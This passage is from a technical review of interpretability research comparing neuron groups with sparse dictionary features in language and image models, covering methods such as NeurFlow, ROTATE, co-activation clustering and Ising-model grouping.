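A sort test measures whether a unit's activations are distinctive enough to identify it. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language model ten passages that activate one unit, ten that activate another, and one new passage. The model had to decide which of the two units the new passage activates.

Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the ten passages were those that activated each unit most strongly, but their scores fell noticeably further than the features' scores when the passages came from the whole range of activations. This supports using only strong activations to group neurons, and means a dictionary is more useful for interpreting weaker activations.

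Randomly chosen units are fairly easy to tell apart, like the intruders in NeuroCartography's human test. Distinguishing two units that represent different colours would be a harder test.

In one example, the dictionary separated concepts that the neurons mixed. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 were active. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "ted". A transcoder had two features whose strongest examples contained only the token "red", and the direction of each was close to a weighted sum of four neurons. For one of these features, the cosine similarity between its direction and the sum was 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron.

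### Neuron groups and dictionary features

None of these studies runs the same behavioural test on neuron groups from a clustering method and on dictionary features. Arora and colleagues choose neurons for one behaviour at a time, and Shabalin and Piotrowski mostly compare single neurons with single features. Neuron groups explained 10.3% of prompts, but there is no equivalent figure for dictionaries. That percentage can't be compared with an FVU or with the share of phrases that a dictionary detects.

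The closest comparison is on addition in Llama-3.1-8B. Feucht and colleagues chose their 28 addition neurons by the direction of the neurons' outputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski used the same criterion to choose 87 transcoder features, then removed each set separately. Accuracy on addition fell from about 94% to 23.6% without the neurons and to 30.6% without the features. So a fairly small set of either kind can be necessary for the same behaviour, although this experiment didn't test whether either set is sufficient.

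Of the 87 features, 63 closely matched neurons, and removing only these reduced accuracy to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and the researchers suspect that they are artefacts of incomplete training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points more than removing the 63 alone. The 24 may be partial substitutes for the 63, like some of the neurons for "an".

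Another experiment compares small sets of neurons with features, but it groups passages. For each of 50 neurons, the researchers divided the passages that activate it into clusters, using either K-means on the activity of the other neurons or the transcoder feature that was most active. A language model then assigned a passage to one of two clusters, seeing only examples from the four neurons most closely associated with each cluster. It was right 76% of the time for K-means and 73% for an ordinary transcoder, with error margins of about 3 points, compared with 50% for guessing. A few co-active neurons can therefore help identify one meaning of a neuron that has several, and K-means was at least as good as the transcoder at separating those meanings.

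Arora and colleagues grouped neurons by hand. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they traced 257 influential neurons, selected 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Changing the strength of a group changed the model's top answer in five of the six cases. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model output the capital of another state. The groups match categories that other researchers had found with transcoders in a different model. This match is encouraging, but it doesn't show which method accounts for more of the behaviour.

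The results for single neurons suggest how faithful groups can be. A group whose members keep their own activations is simply a set of neurons, so it can be as faithful as the 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement. A group with only one overall strength carries less information than its members, so it will probably be less faithful.

Groups of neurons should work best in later layers, where single neurons account for much of what dictionaries find. In early layers, eight neurons together detected phrases almost as well as eight features, so a group could in principle cover a phrase that no single neuron isolates. But clustering by co-activation would probably miss such groups, because a rare phrase barely raises the similarity between two neurons. If each neuron is active on 1% of tokens, a phrase that activates both and ends on one token in 100,000 adds only about 0.0005 to their Jaccard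 similarity.

A direct comparison could apply Shilov and colleagues' three ablation tests to both kinds of unit, using the same prompts, layers and limit on the number of units. For a fair comparison, the experimenter would have to leave out the dictionary's error term when keeping only the chosen features.

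## Combining grouping with dictionaries

Neuron groups can mix concepts when a neuron has several roles, and a dictionary can spread one concept over several features. Combining the methods can reduce both problems. Researchers can split each neuron into parts and then group the parts, or learn a dictionary and then group its features.

### Sorting a neuron's examples before grouping

*NeurFlow* works through an image classifier one class at a time. It cuts the class's images into patches of different sizes and lists the 50 patches that activate each neuron most strongly. Starting from the class output, it then works backwards in three steps:

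1. For each neuron, it selects the 16 neurons in the previous layer whose removal should change that neuron's list of patches the most. It estimates this from gradients, because testing every combination would take too long.
2. It describes each patch by the average activation of every channel in the previous layer, then clusters the neuron's 50 patches by these descriptions.
3. It averages the descriptions in each patch cluster, then clusters these averages across neurons. Two neurons join the same group if each has a patch cluster there.

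Suppose neuron A's list contains 30 patches of petals and 20 of leaves, while B's contains only petals and C's only leaves. A joins one group with B and another with C. NeuroCartography could have put B and C in the same cluster because of A, and the Leiden algorithm would have put A in only one group at each resolution.

The silhouette score determines the number of patch clusters. If a is a patch's average distance to the rest of its cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster, the patch scores (b − a)/max(a, b). For example, a patch with a = 1 and b = 4 scores 0.75. The score isn't defined for a single cluster, so it can't be used by itself to detect that a neuron has only one role. An unnecessary split does little harm, though, if the third step puts both halves in the same group.

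The researchers tested the method on ResNet50 and GoogLeNet. Removing the selected neurons in one late layer of GoogLeNet reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the selected neurons preserved accuracy much better than keeping random ones. The results were unstable when the method selected only four or eight neurons at each step, but accuracy barely dropped when it selected 20 or 24.

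These experiments test only the selection of neurons. A case study of the class "bee" comes closer to testing the groups. In images that ResNet50 had wrongly labelled as bees, the groups for pink petals and for green backgrounds were often strongly active. Removing these groups changed the prediction to another class, while removing random neurons barely affected it. The images whose "bee" score fell most when a group was removed contained that group's concept.

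However, removing a group also removes its neurons from any other groups they belong to. In the example above, removing the petal group would also take neuron A out of the leaf group. Measuring the effect of this removal on images with leaves but no petals would show how separate the two groups are.

The patches also come from a single class, so a neuron that responds to cats and cars may seem to respond only to cats when the class is a breed of cat. Finding both roles requires running the method on several classes and comparing the results.

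### Splitting a neuron's weights

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that splits language-model neurons using only their weights, without running the model on any text. A neuron's weights determine what activates it and what it adds to the residual stream. Multiplying a weight vector by the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final state into logits, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

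If a neuron represents one clear concept, a few tokens should have extreme scores and the rest should be close to average. Kurtosis measures this:

kurtosis = average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3,

where z is a token's score, μ is the average score and σ is the standard deviation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. If ten tokens out of 1,000 score 1 and the rest score 0, the kurtosis is about 95. Earlier research had identified neurons in Llama-2-7B that each promote a single concept, and their median kurtosis was higher than that of 90% of random neurons.

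For a weight vector w, ROTATE looks for a vector v of the same length that minimises

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v) + 1 − cos(v, w).

The first term favours vectors that affect only a few tokens, and the rest keeps v similar to the neuron's weights. Each search produces a "vocabulary channel". The program then hides the tokens that stood out in that channel and searches again, 50 times in all. In one test, 20 searches without hiding tokens kept finding nearly the same channel and accounted for 19% of the weight vector's length, compared with 78% when the program hid them.

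Avrahamy and colleagues applied ROTATE to 100 random neurons in each of four layers. A language model described each channel, then wrote 40 texts that matched the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others. In a second test, a judge saw a text that strongly activated the neuron and had to pick the relevant channel's description from five options. For comparison, the researchers took features from existing SAEs that aligned with the neuron's weights.

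| Layer | Channels that pass | SAE features that pass | Correct choices, channels | Correct choices, SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 55% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 49% | 41% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 55% | 42% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 60% | 49% |

The SAE columns show results for the better of two ways of describing the features. Random channels passed the first test 17–25% of the time, and guessing would give 20% accuracy on the second. ROTATE clearly finds something real, but more than half of its channels failed in Gemma. The SAEs were at a disadvantage because they were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to split neurons.

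Removing channels gave stronger evidence. When Avrahamy and colleagues subtracted a channel from a neuron's input weights, the neuron's activation fell almost to zero on texts that matched the channel and hardly changed on others. The channels were also stable. Across four runs from different random starting points, corresponding channels had an average cosine similarity of 0.9.

ROTATE depends on the vocabulary, so it could miss a concept that doesn't correspond to a few tokens. It also only splits neurons into channels, so a researcher would still have to group the channels across neurons, perhaps by the tokens they share. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B would have 716,800 channels for each type of weight, so it would be more practical to split only the neurons that link otherwise separate groups, as with neuron modes.

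Input channels suit grouping better than output channels. Different texts can trigger different input channels, but a neuron always adds all its output channels together, so putting output channels in separate groups would wrongly imply that the neuron can use one without the others.

### Grouping dictionary features by co-activation

The opposite approach starts with a trained dictionary and clusters its features as if they were neurons. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) did this with 16,000 SAE features from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. They counted two features as co-active if both were active within the same block of 256 tokens. Dividing the features into two groups separated code and mathematics from ordinary English. Dividing them into three also separated the English features for short messages and dialogue from those for scientific papers.

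The clusters based on co-activation also matched clusters based on the features' directions, with agreement 954 standard deviations above chance. With so many features, this shows that the agreement isn't accidental, but not that it is close. The 16,000 features were split into only three groups, averaging more than 5,000 features each, so the groups represent kinds of text rather than individual concepts.

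In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) found much smaller groups using only a few prompts. In one type of prompt, they gave the capitals of three countries and asked for a fourth, such as China's. They recorded SAE features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B, kept the five most active at each token, and linked features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt correlated above 0.9. They then removed features active on more than 1% of ordinary text and treated each set of features that remained connected as a group.

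The three other countries in the prompt help separate features specific to China from features for countries in general. If the prompt has 40 tokens, four of which name countries, a feature active only on "China" and a feature active on all four countries have a correlation of about 0.48, so the method doesn't link them. But two features active only on "China" have a correlation close to 1 whatever they represent, so a feature for large populations could join the group.

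To test the groups, Deng and colleagues switched off the China group and strengthened the Nigeria group, which made the model answer "Abuja" instead of "Beijing". They repeated this for ten countries and three types of fact, and compared the results with those from changing only the most influential feature for each concept.

| What they tried to change | Success with groups | Success with single features |
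|---|---|---|
| The country | 96% | 83% |
| The type of fact | 93% | 83% |
| Both | 90% | 75% |

The groups seem to capture more of each concept than its strongest single feature does. But changing a group alters more features, in more layers, than changing one feature. A fairer comparison would test each group against the same number of features, chosen for their individual influence and without grouping.

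Changing both the word and the operation was harder in other tasks, succeeding 64% of the time for translation and 19% for tasks such as giving a verb's past tense or antonym. Removing the verb groups also reduced accuracy on country facts from 100% to 73%, so those groups weren't specific to verbs. Deng and colleagues chose by hand which groups represented each concept. The features' published descriptions were little help; for example, none of the groups from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain.

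### A concept in three pieces

Feature splitting can leave a concept with no feature of its own, only narrower features that may rarely be active together. Suppose a dictionary has features for beagles, poodles and terriers but none for dogs in general. Each is active on 1,000 of 100,000 tokens, and any two are active together on only 2. Each feature's direction is 0.8 times a general "dog" direction plus 0.6 times a breed-specific direction, where the dog direction and the breed-specific directions are all perpendicular to one another.

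| Measure for any two of the features | Value | Could it link them? |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity on the same tokens | 0.001 | No |
| z-score on the same tokens | −2.5 | No |
| Cosine similarity of their directions | 0.64 | Yes, with a threshold of 0.5 |
| Overlap of the ten tokens they promote most, if six are shared | 0.43 | Yes, with a threshold of 0.4 |

Simple co-activation fails to group the features for different dog breeds because they are active together less often than the 10 times expected by chance. Counting co-activation within longer blocks of text, as Li and colleagues did, might link them, because a page about dogs may mention several breeds. But it might also add features for vets and dog leads to the group.

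Grouping features by similarity of direction works here because the three features share a component. Averaging their directions gives a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the general "dog" direction, compared with 0.8 for each feature alone. Grouping therefore recovers most of a concept that was missing from the dictionary.

Grouping features by how similar their outputs are also works in this case, but it can link unrelated features. For example, a feature for "hot" might also promote "dog" because of the phrase "hot dog".

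The negative z-score is itself a clue, since features that divide up one concept should avoid each other. With ten times as much text and the same proportions, it would be −8. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use this clue in an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It sets the probability of a pattern of active features to

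p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i),

where s_i is 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't. The number h_i accounts for how often the feature is active. The coupling J_ij is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they avoid each other, after allowing for the other features. The method groups features with strong couplings of either sign.

Applied to an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias without any labels. It also found a group for measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts, which the researchers hadn't looked for. However, unrelated features can also have negative couplings. For example, a feature active only on the word "apple" and one active only on "Tuesday" are never active on the same token. Bhalla and colleagues consider it an unreliable workaround to group features after training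 the SAE, because many features respond to a mixture of things.

A group's strength should be the sum or the maximum of its members' strengths. Zhang and colleagues instead require all the members to be active at once, which would select almost nothing in the dog example. NeurFlow's score for how strongly a group's concept is present has the same limitation, because it is close to zero if any member is inactive.

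### Concepts with more than one dimension

Some concepts may need several directions even in a perfect dictionary. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation separates it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. Weekdays arranged in a circle are irreducible because a day's position along one axis restricts its position along the other, whereas latitude and longitude could be two independent parts.

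Two perpendicular axes are enough to describe the circle, but representing most days would then take two active features. The sparsity penalty favours one feature for each part of the circle, so a dictionary tends to split it into separate features.

To reassemble concepts that a dictionary splits across several features, Engels and colleagues linked features whose directions had a cosine similarity above a threshold, and treated each connected set as a group. They then rebuilt the model's activations using only the features in one group and looked for shapes in the result. In GPT-2, they found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. By intervening on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they showed that these models use circles of days and months to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

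If the seven days of the week are represented by evenly spaced directions on a circle, neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, while days three apart have one of −0.90. A similarity threshold of 0.5 links each day only to its two neighbours, but these links connect all seven days into one group. At a threshold of 0.7, no days are linked, leaving seven separate features.

Grouping features by similarity of direction doesn't always work. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on the three strongest features for each of three concepts: colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation, which measures how often one feature is active when another is, separated the concepts most clearly. Cosine similarity and ordinary correlation failed to separate them. The test covered only nine features, and its models and dictionaries differed from those of Engels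 and colleagues, but the conflicting results are a good reason to try several measures.

A circular plot can also make a model's representation look more continuous than it is. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved an early activation in Llama-3.1-8B steadily around the weekday circle. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if there were seven separate states. The points between days didn't represent time of day either. Mentioning a time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44–60 degrees apart. In ordinary web text, activations clustered around the seven days, and the gaps between them were empty.

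Bhalla and colleagues, by contrast, found that the output changed smoothly as they moved an activation from Wednesday to Thursday. The layer may explain the difference, since Gupta and colleagues also saw smoother changes when they intervened near the output. In the early layer, seven features may describe the days fairly well, with the group showing their order.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) builds groups into the dictionary itself, so one unit can contain several directions without a separate clustering step. It compares its groups with ordinary SAE features on the circle of months, using units that are active on at least 20% of the occurrences of some month's name and on less than 1% of other text.

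### Checking a two-step method

Grouping features can't recover anything that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Bhalla and colleagues analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, but nearly 15% could still be missing. Deng and colleagues replaced the model's activations with SAE reconstructions in every layer they edited, so part of the change in output could come from reconstruction errors. Running the model with the reconstructions but without changing any features would measure that part.

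Splitting neurons avoids the dictionary's error but is incomplete in other ways. NeurFlow uses only the 50 strongest patches, and ROTATE's channels don't account for the whole weight vector.

Both combinations also add settings. Three dictionary widths, three values of L0 and four grouping thresholds give 36 possible results, and choosing the one with the tidiest groups would exaggerate how well the method works. Researchers should choose the settings on one set of texts and run the ablation tests on another. They should also repeat the grouping on shuffled data, as they would for neuron groups.

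Dictionaries from repeated training runs should be compared by the spaces their groups span, because the individual features can differ even when the spaces match. Suppose one dictionary covers a circle with features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300. No feature in one has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any feature in the other, so a feature-by-feature comparison would find no agreement, even though both groups span the same plane. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of the instability of SAEs, which comparing the spaces can test.
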